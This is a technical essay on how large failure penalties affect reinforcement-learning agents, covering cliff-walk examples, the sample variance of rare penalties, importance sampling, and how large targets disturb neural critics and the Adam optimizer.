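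No finite penalty gives exactly the same policy as a constraint that forbids fatal actions, but a large enough one can come as close as the designer likes. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that for any tolerance, there is a penalty above which each fatal action has a probability below the tolerance and the rest of the policy is within the tolerance of the constrained one. They also prove that above some finite penalty, the policy's *mode*, which always takes the most likely action, is safe and exactly the same as in the constrained problem. Raising the penalty C therefore keeps changing the optimal policy, but by less and less, and above some point it no longer changes which action is most likely. This matters in practice because engineers often deploy the mode after training.

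Massiani and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the right-hand column. Three cells in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the right-hand column. In the *fenced* version, the agent cannot move into the cliff.

The agent kept its distance from the cliff even though a fence prevented it from falling. It has only three possible moves next to the fence, so its entropy there is at most ln 3, or about 1.10, which also lowers the value of cells that lead toward the fence. As the temperature rose, the most likely path moved farther from the fence and took longer to reach the target. When entropy was the only reward, the most likely moves from the left side led to the top-left corner rather than the target. The size of the penalty can't explain this detour, since the fenced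 version has no penalty.

In a second version, Massiani and colleagues removed the fence and penalized falls. A large enough penalty gave nearly the same behavior as the fence, but the penalty had to rise with the temperature. One reason is that a fallen agent stays in the cliff, where it no longer loses reward for each step and all four actions have the same effect. It can act completely at random there and collect the full bonus for randomness forever. With their discount factor of 0.95, that bonus adds up to about 28 at a temperature of 1 and 280 at a temperature of 10. Massiani and colleagues found that a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty.

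They see the extra distance as an advantage because it protects the agent against disturbances it did not meet in training. To test this, they trained a simulated pendulum to lean toward 40 degrees, an angle its motor is too weak to hold, with a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90 degrees. They then ran the most likely actions with random disturbances of up to half the strongest control input. Agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, and those trained at 0.9 avoided it in essentially all of them. The agents trained at 0.9 leaned less far and so earned less reward.

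This is good evidence that the distance can be useful, though the experiment varied the temperature, not the penalty. Whether the distance is worth the lost reward depends on how much noise the agent will face in use. At high temperatures, some of the study's simulated hopping robots learned to stand still, which is very robust but does not accomplish the task.

### Agents that never stop exploring

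An agent with an entropy bonus can respond to a larger penalty by making fatal actions rarer, and it gives up only a limited amount of the bonus. An agent that explores at a fixed rate can't do this. Under the common *ε-greedy* rule, it picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently thinks is best. If one of four actions is fatal and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the fatal one at least 2.5% of the time, however large the penalty C is.

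One example is the cliff walk from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. The agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping into the cliff gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start, with no discounting. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17.

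Two algorithms learn different routes with ε = 0.1. Both store a value Q(s, a) for each action in each cell and adjust it toward a target after every step. If an action earns a reward of r and leads to cell s′, the targets are

- Q-learning: r + max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best next action;
- SARSA: r + Q(s′, a′), the value of the next action the agent actually takes.

Q-learning estimates how well the agent would do if it stopped exploring, so it learns the route along the edge. SARSA includes the agent's random moves in its estimate, so it learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning earns less reward during training because random moves keep taking the agent over the edge.

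An agent that walks along the edge past all ten cliff cells falls on more than a fifth of its crossings. An agent one row farther back falls only if it makes two bad moves in a row, which happens on fewer than 1% of crossings. These figures leave out the starting cell, which borders the cliff and carries the same risk on every route. At C = 100, the expected penalty for falls on the edge route is about 25 per crossing, which far outweighs the few extra steps of a longer route.

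A larger penalty has almost no effect on what Q-learning learns. The edge route is worth −13 at any C, and only the values of stepping into the cliff change, from −113 at C = 100 to −1,013 at C = 1,000. The agent does worse during training because each accidental fall carries a larger penalty, but if it stops exploring afterward, it walks along the edge without falling. The theorem describes this case well, at least when the values are in a table. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) trains both algorithms on a similar grid with much heavier exploration (ε = 0.3), and Q-learning still learns to walk right above the cliff.

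For SARSA, the penalty C is part of the value of every cell from which the agent might slip. A larger penalty lowers the values of cells near the cliff, so the route moves away from it. Each additional row reduces the risk of a fall by a factor of roughly 40 and adds two steps, so on a taller grid the distance from the cliff would grow slowly as C increased. On the standard grid, SARSA already takes a long route at C = 100, and once the route follows the top row, a larger penalty lowers the values without changing the path.

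The agent in the cliff walk still heads for the goal because every step gives a reward of −1, so refusing to cross would add penalties without end. If waiting carries little or no penalty, permanent exploration can make it better not to cross at all. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) describes a version in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, while a fall gives −1 and ends the episode. The agent also gets a tiny reward for visiting the first few cells above the cliff, and it has to go through a narrow passage to reach the far side. With ε = 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy was to stay on the near side. The penalty for falling was no larger than the reward for success, so inaction can be optimal without an extreme C when the agent's moves are this unreliable. Lowering ε to 0.1 in and around the passage improved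 the results.

Shani and colleagues also prove that the best policy for an agent that keeps exploring is the ordinary optimal policy of a slightly different world, one in which the random moves come from the environment. This puts the agent in the same position as the delivery robot, since it faces a risk that it can't remove by being careful. They bound the resulting loss, compared with an optimal agent that does not explore, by

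ε · L / (1 − γ),

assuming the agent has learned its values exactly. L is the most an agent can lose by taking one random action and acting optimally from then on. Next to a cliff with one fatal action out of four, L is roughly C/4 when C is large. The bound is then about 2.5C for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. It is a worst case, and an agent that can cheaply keep away from the cliff will lose much less.

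Taking exploration into account can also improve learning. An agent that keeps falling off the cliff sees little of what lies beyond it, while a more cautious one gets farther and gathers more useful experience. Shani and colleagues tested this on five Atari games in which one wrong move can end the episode. They trained a standard DQN and a variant that treats its exploration as part of the environment, both with ε = 0.01, and then tested them with ε = 0.001. The variant scored higher on four games, including Riverraid (12,846 against 9,049), and slightly lower on Breakout.

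Designers often lower ε gradually during training. In the cliff walk, as ε approaches zero, SARSA's route moves back to the edge and ends up the same as Q-learning's, whatever the penalty. This requires the agent to keep visiting the cells near the cliff often enough to correct the low values it gave them earlier, when it was still falling.

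## How many samples a rare, heavy penalty needs

The examples so far treated the probability of failure as known, but a learning agent has to estimate it from the episodes it has played. When a penalty is rare and heavy, those episodes are a very noisy sample. As the agent explores less, it also has fewer falls from which to learn how dangerous a route is.

### The variance of a rare penalty

Suppose an episode ends in failure with probability p, and each failure costs C. The cost of an episode has a mean of pC, and its square has a mean of pC², so its variance is

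pC² − (pC)² = p(1 − p)C².

If failures are unrelated to the other rewards, this adds directly to the variance of the return.

If an episode fails with probability p = 1/10,000 and each failure carries a penalty of C = 10,000, the mean penalty per episode is 1 and the standard deviation is about 100. An average over n episodes has a standard error of 100/√n, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about a million episodes, of which about 100 end in failure.

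Most training batches are far smaller. About 90% of batches of 1,000 episodes contain no failure, so their average penalty per episode is 0. Another 9% contain exactly one failure, which makes the average 10. The correct value is 1, which no single batch of this size can give, although the average over many batches will. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, similarly notes that estimating a tiny p by counting failures will more likely than not give 0.

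An agent needs about (1 − p)/(pδ²) episodes to estimate the expected penalty to within a fraction δ of its true value, where p is the failure rate (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*). The size of the penalty, C, does not affect this number. Estimating to within 10% takes about 100 failures, which means 10¹¹ episodes if the failure rate is one in a billion. Failure rates in robotics are higher, but the estimate still takes many trials. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for the Go2, a four-legged robot, so 100 failures would take about 280,000 trials.

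The size of C matters because the agent adds the penalty to other rewards, which don't grow with it. If C rises tenfold and p stays the same, the standard error also rises tenfold, and the agent needs a hundred times as many episodes to bring it back to its original size.

A designer may also raise C because failures have become rarer, to keep the expected cost noticeable. If the expected cost stays fixed at m = pC, the variance is mC − m², so it still grows with C:

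| Failure probability | Penalty C | Standard deviation | Episodes for a standard error of 0.1 | Batches of 1,000 with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.004% |
| 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 90% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 million | 99.9% |

The expected cost is 1 in every row, so an agent with perfect knowledge would treat the three cases alike.

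### Comparing two policies

Suppose two policies earn 11 and 10 per episode from their task, and each fails once in 10,000 episodes on average, with a penalty of 10,000. The first is better by 1. If the agent tries each for 1,000 episodes and the task rewards have no noise of their own, it ranks them wrongly about 9% of the time, because a single failure lowers a policy's average by 10, ten times the real difference. With 10,000 episodes each, it ranks them wrongly 13% of the time and finds a tie another 22% of the time. More data raises the error rate at first because failures begin to appear before there are enough of them to average out. The agent needs about 80,000 episodes of each policy before the true difference is twice its standard error.

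The comparison is harder if the policy with the higher task reward also fails more often. Suppose the first policy fails three times in 10,000 episodes. Its true return is 8, against 9 for the second, so the agent should now prefer the second. But in 1,000 episodes of each, the riskier policy has no more failures than the safer one 76% of the time, and the agent then wrongly ranks it first because of its higher task reward. Raising C to 10 million would not change that figure, because a batch without failures contains no penalty of any size. At C = 10,000, a reliable comparison takes about 160,000 episodes of each.

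### How the noise affects a critic

Many critics *bootstrap*, as Q-learning and SARSA do, which means they learn from their own estimate of the next state's value instead of waiting for the full return. Each update moves the estimate toward the target by a fraction α of the gap between them, where α is the learning rate.

If an agent fails immediately on one in 10,000 visits to a state, with a penalty of 10,000, and otherwise receives nothing, the state's true value is −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, a failure lowers the critic's estimate by about 100, and each safe visit then moves it 1% of the way back toward 0. The estimate passes −1 after about 460 safe visits and keeps rising. Since failures are 10,000 visits apart on average, the critic underestimates the danger about 95% of the time and greatly overestimates it for most of the rest. Reducing the estimate's standard deviation to 0.1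 would require a learning rate of about 0.000002, which would make the critic extremely slow to learn anything else.

Bootstrapping also spreads the error to earlier states. Their targets are based on this state's estimated value, so one failure can lower the estimates for a whole stretch of the route.

The agent's choices can then prolong the error. Suppose a risky action earns 12 and carries the same risk, so it is worth 11, and a safe alternative is worth 10. After a failure, the estimate for the risky action drops from nearly 12 to about −88. The agent would need about 390 more tries without a failure to bring the estimate back above 10. An ε-greedy agent with four actions and ε = 0.01 tries a given action with a lower estimate once in 400 visits, so this takes about 156,000 visits. On average, the agent uses the better action for about 10,000 visits and avoids it for the next 156,000.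 With C = 100 and p = 1/100, the expected penalty would be the same, but each failure would lower the estimate by only about 1.

This is exploration collapse caused by one piece of bad luck. It can happen to a skilled agent late in training, unlike the collapse of a beginner that falls all the time.

Bootstrapping can also save data. Suppose a failure requires four slips in a row, each with a probability of 1/10. An agent that counts only complete failures needs about a million episodes to estimate the probability of failure with an error of 10%. If it can start from any of the four stages, it can estimate the probability of each slip separately and multiply the results. This takes about 3,600 observations per stage, or 14,400 in all, for the same error.

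In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) study a method that fits a table of values to all the recorded steps at once. They prove that if failures happen through a chain of fairly common steps, the amount of data this method needs grows no faster than the cube of the number of states, even in problems where averaging complete episodes takes exponentially more.

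The result depends on starting often enough in every state. In the four-slip example, if every episode starts at the beginning, only one in 1,000 reaches the last stage, and the advantage over counting failures disappears. Cheng and Weare saw a similar effect when they drew the starting states from those the system visits naturally. The error grew exponentially with the number of states, and with 80 states the method usually failed to produce an estimate. They also note that standard online updates, which adjust the values after each step, converge very slowly when the event is rare. A neural-network critic that learns online from the agent's own experience therefore may not need fewer samples than counting failures.

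### How the noise affects a policy-gradient update

The two policies with returns of 8 and 9 can also be treated as two routes that one agent chooses between with equal probability. If the agent's policy has a single adjustable weight, the average policy-gradient step is 0.25 toward the safer route, before it is multiplied by the learning rate.

A batch of 1,000 episodes, with 500 on each route, rarely produces that step. About 82% of batches contain no failure, and these give a step of 0.25 toward the riskier route, which has the higher task reward. A single failure on the riskier route gives a step of 4.75 toward the safer one, and a single failure on the safer route gives a step of 5.25 toward the riskier one. Only about 13% of batches move the policy in the right direction. The average step is still correct, but the agent drifts toward the riskier route most of the time and occasionally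 makes a large jump. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes this problem for self-driving cars, where the gradient estimate is unbiased but its variance is so large that it can mislead learning.

Limiting the size of the steps reduces the noise but can introduce a bias. If the algorithm caps each step at 1, the average step becomes about 0.1 toward the riskier route, because the cap shrinks the rare large corrections but not the frequent small errors. Real algorithms limit updates in more complicated ways, so we can't infer the size of the bias in practice from this example.

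### Making failures more frequent in the data

*Importance sampling* is the standard remedy. The agent trains or tests in a simulation where failures are more common than in reality, and the algorithm gives each failure less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the real probability of an episode x and q(x) is its probability in the simulation, the estimate of the expected cost is

(1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · cost(xᵢ).

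Suppose the simulation raises the failure probability from 1/10,000 to 1/2. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0002, so a penalty of 10,000 counts as 2. Half the episodes contribute 2 and the other half contribute 0. The mean is still 1 and the standard deviation is now 1, so a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 episodes instead of a million.

In this toy case nobody needs a simulation, since anyone who knows p and C can multiply them. The method is useful when the probability of an event is known but its consequences are not. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) studied that case in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. Their events are things like a gust of wind or a broken cable, which happen regardless of what the agent does. The simulator raises the probability of such an event from p to q, and the critic's target becomes

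w · (r + γV(s′)),

where w is p/q if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The algorithm starts with q = 1/2 and then adjusts it to match the share of the state's value that comes from rare events, so events with larger consequences appear more often.

In Frank and colleagues' first test, on small random problems with an event probability of 0.001, their method was more accurate than an ordinary critic given 2,300 times as many steps of experience. The second test used a telecommunications network linking ten cities, with heavy penalties for undelivered traffic. Each link failed about once in four years, and the method learned to simulate a failure about every 54 days. Its estimates settled quickly, while the ordinary critic's were noisy and took much longer to reach the same value.

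Later methods learn which disturbances cause failures. Corso and colleagues tested one such method on a simulated pendulum that fell over in about 2 of every 100,000 episodes. With 50,000 episodes, plain counting was off by about 100% on average, while the best versions of their method were off by 10 or 11%. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimated the crash risk of a simulated car turning left across traffic, which was 1.7 in a million. Its method settled on an estimate after about 1,000 episodes. The paper compares this with 1.76 million episodes for plain counting, but that many would only give a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The method's estimates also varied between runs by more than the true risk, so they give its order of magnitude at best.

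Language models make importance sampling easier in one respect, because developers can compute the exact probability that a model gives to any answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a modified, less safe version of a model to produce harmful answers more often, then reweights them to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues also sample from an altered model in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). In the settings they could check best, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling with the same computation, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

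All these methods measure the risk of a fixed policy. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) used Frank and colleagues' approach to train a policy. The agent decides which server should run a mobile user's application and whether to keep a backup on another server. A server fails with probability 0.01 at each step. In the smaller test, a failure without a backup carried a penalty of 4,000, or 40 per step on average, while communication delays carried penalties of 2 to 10. Ordinary Q-learning, trained with failures at their natural rate, did not learn to protect the user, and according to the paper, agents trained without importance sampling learned only a "uniform or random policy." With importance sampling, the agent learned to keep a backup on a different server, which increased the storage penalty but lowered the average total penalty.

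This is good evidence that a penalty's rarity can change the learned policy, since the penalty and the best policy were the same for both agents. The comparison doesn't test the effect of the penalty's size, because it didn't include different failure penalties on the same problem.

### Where importance sampling fails

Engineers need a simulator, or some other control over how often the rare event occurs. They can't control how often gusts of wind hit a robot outdoors, and they would not want to crash more real cars to improve an estimate. They also need to know the event's real probability, or at least the ratio of that probability to the simulated one. If a cable fails twice as often as the simulator's designers believe, the estimate of the expected penalty from cable failures will be about half what it should be, however long the simulation runs.

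Long episodes can also make the variance very large, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose each step independently has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average weight is 1, but the variance of the product over 100 steps is about 5 billion. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, avoid the product by estimating how much more often the simulation visits each state than the real system does, and weighting by state. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), the weights can shrink to zero or explode during training. Its method limits them, which adds some bias. Even for a single draw, the variance can be infinite if the simulation makes some failures much too rare. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) adds a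 constraint that keeps the variance finite, but according to the paper, it may still be too large for the number of samples available.

A simulation may also miss a kind of failure. The pendulum in Corso and colleagues' experiment could fall left or right. In one setting, a version of their method that learned only one pattern of disturbances tended to find falls in only one direction, and it underestimated the risk by about half. The ten runs gave nearly the same estimate, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the error. One of the methods that Xu and colleagues compared with their own produced many crashes but still estimated the risk as close to zero, probably because it had found only some of the ways to crash.

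When engineers can't change the failure rate, they can sometimes learn from near misses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, fit a curve to the largest observed losses and use it to estimate even larger ones. In a financial hedging problem, policies trained this way lost less in extreme markets than policies trained on the observed losses alone. The method needs losses of varying size, which a fixed penalty C doesn't provide, so a robot's designer would have to record something like the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle.

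### Whether one failure is enough

A child learns not to touch a hot stove after one burn, so it may seem that an agent shouldn't need a million trials either.

If an action always causes failure in a recognizable situation, one failure is enough to learn the penalty. In the cliff walk, a step off the edge has the same result every time, so an agent with a table of values can learn the full penalty from one fall if its learning rate is 1. The variance p(1 − p)C² is zero when p = 1. The same is true in the deterministic worlds of Massiani and colleagues' theorem, provided the agent recognizes the state when it returns. A policy-gradient method without a good critic may still need many failures in these cases, because it applies the crash penalty to every action in the episode.

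One failure is weak evidence of a small difference in risk. The delivery robot's fast route failed once in 1,000 trips and its slow route once in 2,000. If the robot uses both equally, there is a one-in-three chance that the first failure will happen on the slow route, which is the safer one. The robot would need about 24,000 trips on each route before the difference in risk was twice its standard error.

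Under a very large penalty, a learning agent avoids an action after one crash, whether the action always causes a crash or the crash was bad luck. Avoiding the action is right in the first case, but in the second the agent may give up its best option.

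## What large penalties do to neural networks and their gradients

The proof by Massiani and colleagues assumes that the values of safe states stay fixed while the values of doomed states fall, and a neural network with shared weights can't guarantee that. A large penalty can also produce a training gradient thousands of times larger than usual.

### How a drop in value spreads to safe states

A critic usually learns by squared error. If it predicts f(x) for state x and the target is y, the loss is ½(y − f(x))². A small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the prediction for another state, x′, by about

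η · (y − f(x)) · [∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)].

The factor y − f(x) is the error. The product in square brackets measures how much the two predictions depend on the same weights. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) explains that when this product is positive, an update for one input carries over to the other. In extreme cases, an update for a single input spreads to all inputs.

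Suppose the network predicts 0 for a state where the agent then crashes, and one update moves that prediction 1% of the way to the target. The same update moves the prediction for a nearby safe state, which the network correctly values at 10, a fifth as far. With a crash penalty of C = 10, the two predictions fall by 0.1 and 0.02. With C = 10,000, they fall by 100 and 20, so the estimate for the safe state drops from 10 to −10 even though the agent has never failed there.

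Later visits to the safe state raise its estimate again, but the network still has to fit a cliff. Say that every safe cell is worth 10 and every cell past the edge is worth −C. A network that fits this drop with a smooth S-shaped curve might estimate the value d steps from the edge, on the safe side, as

10 − (10 + C) / (1 + e^d).

| Penalty C | One step from the edge | Three steps | Five steps | Width of the strip with negative estimates |
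|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 9.9 | none |
| 100 | −20 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 2 cells |
| 1,000 | −262 | −38 | 3.2 | 4 cells |
| 10,000 | −2,682 | −465 | −57 | 6 cells |

If the agent can stay put for a return of 0, it will avoid every cell with a negative estimate. These cells are within ln(C/10) steps of the edge, so each tenfold increase in C widens the strip it avoids by about 2.3 steps. If the only path to the goal runs three steps from the edge, the agent takes it at C = 100 but not at C = 1,000. Both penalties are above the threshold and the path is equally safe, so this is distortion in the strict sense. By avoiding the strip, the agent also stops collecting the experience that would make the fit more accurate.

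The smooth curve also overestimates the value of failing. At C = 3, its estimate for the first cell past the edge is about 0.5, so falling seems slightly better than staying put. With a table of separate values, any positive penalty would prevent this, but here C has to exceed about 3.7. A network can therefore benefit from a penalty somewhat above the theoretical threshold, even though a very large one hurts it.

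The width of the curve is an assumption. A real network can learn a steeper drop with enough data near the edge, and how well it does so depends partly on the training method. *Error whitening* (2026) compares several optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates, on a problem whose optimal value function is S-shaped. Networks trained with Adam, the most common optimizer in deep reinforcement learning, failed to learn the function's basic structure. Only the Gauss–Newton method, which corrects for the way outputs share weights, recovered the S shape. The comparison left out the stabilizing techniques that practitioners normally use, and it did not vary a failure penalty.

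### Why one large error dominates an update

The gradient of the squared-error loss with respect to the prediction is the error, f(x) − y. It therefore has no upper limit, as Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) point out in *XQC*, a paper on making critics easier to train. If a critic predicts 0, a target of −1 gives a gradient of 1, and a target of −1,000 gives a gradient of 1,000.

Algorithms normally average the gradient over a batch. In a batch of 256 steps with one error of 1,000 and 255 errors of 1, the large error makes up about 80% of the total even if all the small ones push the weights in the same direction. In practice the small errors partly cancel, so the large error's share is higher.

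### What Adam does with a single spike

Adam doesn't use the gradient directly. For each weight it keeps two running averages, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g,

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g².

It then changes the weight by η · m/√v. (A small constant in the denominator and a correction for the first few steps make no difference here.) If the gradient g is always 1, both averages settle at 1 and every step has length η.

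Now suppose one gradient is 1,000 and the later ones are 1 again. The spike raises m to about 101 and v to about 1,001, whose square root is 31.6, so that step is about 3.2 times as long as usual. Since m falls by only a tenth at each step, the spike keeps pushing the weight in the same direction for several dozen steps. In total it moves the weight about as far as 32 ordinary steps would, compared with 1,000 under plain gradient descent.

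The second average, v, takes much longer to recover. Once the spike has faded from m, v is still close to 1,000, so an ordinary gradient produces a step about 32 times smaller than before. Steps take about 5,800 updates to return to half their normal length and about 8,400 to reach 90%. In total, the weight loses movement equal to about 5,600 ordinary steps, far more than the 32 it gained from the spike. If a failure like this occurs once every 10,000 updates, the affected weights lose more than half of their ordinary learning.

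Raising the spike to 1,000,000 barely changes the jump, which is still about as long as 32 ordinary steps. But the steps after it start at about 1/32,000 of their normal length and take about 19,600 updates to return to half of it. In *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026) show that when one gradient of size M is followed by ordinary ones, the time Adam needs to recover from the spike grows with the logarithm of M. Their general bound implies that, with these settings, no sequence of gradients can make a single step longer than about 7.3η. A larger penalty therefore can't move the weights arbitrarily far in one step, but it can keep them nearly still for longer.

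This example assumes that the ordinary gradients point the same way. If they fluctuate around zero, ordinary steps mostly cancel and the jump matters more. The slowdown also depends on the decay rate of v. At a decay rate of 0.95, which is common in language-model pretraining, the spike of 1,000 moves the weight only about as far as six ordinary steps, and later steps recover to half their ordinary length in about 190 updates.

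There is some evidence that spikes of this size do harm in practice. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found gradients up to 1,000 times larger than typical ones while pretraining small language models. Setting the spikes to zero made a model with 60 million parameters better at predicting text. Those spikes didn't come from penalties, and pretraining isn't reinforcement learning, but the optimizer was the same.

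A sudden run of failures after a long quiet period can cause a different problem, because v is then too small for the new gradients. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) saw the effect of outdated averages in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, when they abruptly changed the labels that a small image classifier was learning. The first updates were so large that many of the network's units stopped responding to any input. Resetting Adam's averages before the change roughly halved the number of these dead units.

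### What gradient clipping changes

Most training code clips the gradient before passing it to Adam, usually by shortening the whole gradient to a maximum length while keeping its direction. Suppose the ordinary part of a batch's gradient has length 1, the part from a failure has length 1,000, and the two are at right angles. Clipping the gradient to a length of 1 shrinks the failure part to almost exactly 1 and the ordinary part to 0.001. The step is no larger than usual, but the agent learns almost nothing from the rest of the batch.

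The next batch is normal again. Adam received a gradient of length 1, so its averages stay close to their usual values and the long slowdown doesn't occur. Raising the penalty tenfold makes almost no difference, since the clipped gradient already pointed in the failure's direction. A designer who clips gradients may therefore see little effect from a penalty that would severely impair the same agent without clipping.

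Clipping removes most of a rare failure's influence on training. If a gradient of 1,000 appears once in 10,000 updates, it contributes 0.1 per update on average. Clipped to 1, it contributes 0.0001. In the earlier two-route example, this bias turned the average step toward the riskier route. It can make an agent too reckless, while spillover from the cliff makes it too timid, so the net effect of a large penalty on an agent trained with clipping is hard to predict.

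### Scaling every reward or enlarging one

Multiplying every reward by 100 is very different from multiplying only the failure penalty by 100. When every reward is multiplied, all the gradients grow together. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the optimizer, shows that a common factor c cancels in the update, because m (the running average of the gradient) and √v (the square root of the running average of the squared gradient) both grow by c. A policy-gradient method whose advantages all grow by the same factor therefore makes essentially the same updates with Adam.

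The cancellation is less complete for a critic, because its outputs have to become 100 times larger while Adam's steps stay the same size. Any entropy bonus also has to grow by the same factor to keep its relative importance. Still, an agent with rewards of 100 and a penalty of 1,000 faces much the same learning problem as one with rewards of 1 and a penalty of 10.

When an agent receives rewards of 1 and a penalty of 1,000, scaling them all by the same factor cannot make their gradients similar in size, so the spike and the slowdown remain. Experiments that scale all rewards together are therefore weak evidence about the effects of heavy failure penalties.

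### Large targets and loss of plasticity

*Plasticity* is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Lyle and colleagues count it as lost when a network can no longer reduce its training error as well as a freshly initialized one could. Earlier researchers had struggled to explain this loss. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested several suspected causes, including large weights and dead units, and mostly found that they did not explain it.

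Lyle and colleagues suspected that large training targets were partly responsible. They tested this without any reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of 10,000 images. Each image x had an effectively random target,

sin(10⁵ · g(x)) + b,

where g is a network with random weights and b is a constant offset of 0, 8, 16 or 32. A second network first learned these targets. It then had to learn a new random set, with either the same offset or none. The larger the first offset, the worse the network did on the second task, in both versions. A constant offset should be easy to learn, because a network can simply add it at the output.

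The networks instead built the offset into their internal features, along a single direction that became much stronger than all the others. The features' largest singular value, which measures that direction's strength, rose from roughly 10³ for targets centered on 0 to 10⁸ for targets centered on 100. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

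When Lyle and colleagues made the targets more spread out but kept their mean at zero, the networks did not lose plasticity. They concluded that the harm comes from a large mean, "and not necessarily large targets in general."

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Stop Regressing* with an offset that rose from 0 to 32 in steps of 8. They trained the network for 5,000 updates at each offset, with new random targets each time, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Networks trained with squared error fitted each new set of targets more slowly as the offset rose. Networks that predicted a probability for each of 101 possible values reached about the same error at every offset.

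Both experiments shifted every target by the same amount, whereas a penalty of 10,000 that occurs once in 10,000 episodes shifts the mean return by only 1. The results therefore don't show that a rare penalty damages a network late in training.

These results are more relevant to the beginning of training. If an untrained agent with a penalty of 1,000 fails on half its attempts, its average return is about −500. The critic first has to learn large negative values and then, as the agent improves, small ones. This resembles the test in which a network learned targets with a large offset and then targets without one. Early failures could plausibly hamper later learning in this way, but neither team tested this.

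Those tests may overstate the danger because they switch abruptly, while an agent's failure rate usually falls gradually. In another of Lyle and colleagues' experiments, replacing all of a network's training labels at once did much more harm than replacing 1% at a time. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also finds that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually.

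Later work in reinforcement learning supports parts of this account. Palenicek and colleagues trained critics for a simulated dog with 12 combinations of loss function and normalization. Predicting probabilities instead of a single number made the optimization problem much better conditioned, and the better-conditioned critics tended to earn higher returns. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions of three simulated robots. Noise sped up the loss of plasticity on the harder tasks, and periodically resetting the networks to random weights helped. In the hardest settings, though, the main cause of failure was divergence in the critic's estimates. The experiment did not add noise to the rewards, so it is at best indirect evidence about rare penalties.

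### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is *reward clipping*. DQN's developers limited every reward in Atari games to between −1 and 1, which let them use the same settings for many games. Clipping this way reduces a failure penalty of 10,000 to 1, the same size as an ordinary reward. Klein and colleagues note that clipping may discard useful information, and with a failure penalty it discards the size that the designer chose.

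The *Huber loss* limits the effect of large errors instead of limiting rewards. It behaves like squared error for small errors, but its gradient never exceeds a fixed size, usually 1. The critic learns the right value more slowly if the failure happens every time, and never learns it if the failure is rare. If an agent fails on one in 10,000 visits to a state, with a penalty of 10,000, the true value is −1, but the critic's estimate settles at about −0.0001.

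*Pop-Art* (van Hasselt et al., 2016) tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the critic's targets and trains the network to predict (y − μ)/σ for each target y. Whenever μ and σ change, it adjusts the last layer so that the predictions, converted back to the original units, stay the same. Subtracting the mean directly addresses the problem that Lyle and colleagues found, and the stated rewards don't change.

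Rare failures still produce large targets under Pop-Art. A penalty with probability p lies about 1/√p standard deviations from the mean, whatever its size, so a failure that happens once in 10,000 times has a normalized target of about −100. The larger the penalty, the more Pop-Art shrinks other differences. At that failure rate, a penalty of 10,000 gives a standard deviation of about 100, so a difference of 1 between two actions becomes 0.01. With a penalty of 1,000,000, it becomes 0.0001, and the network may never learn it. Dividing all rewards by a running standard deviation of the returns, as Palenicek and colleagues do, has the same drawback.

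*Logarithmic transforms* compress large numbers. A common one replaces x with ln(1 + x) if x is positive and −ln(1 − x) if it is negative, so 10 becomes 2.4 and −10,000 becomes −9.2. Applying it to the rewards changes the task, because a penalty of 1,000,000 is then only 1.5 times as bad as one of 10,000.

Applying the transform to the critic's targets can distort its value estimates, even if the algorithm reverses the transform before using them. A critic trained by squared error learns the average of the transformed targets, which is not the transform of their average. In the state with a true value of −1, the transformed targets average about −0.0009, and reversing the transform hardly changes that number, so the critic underestimates the danger about a thousandfold.

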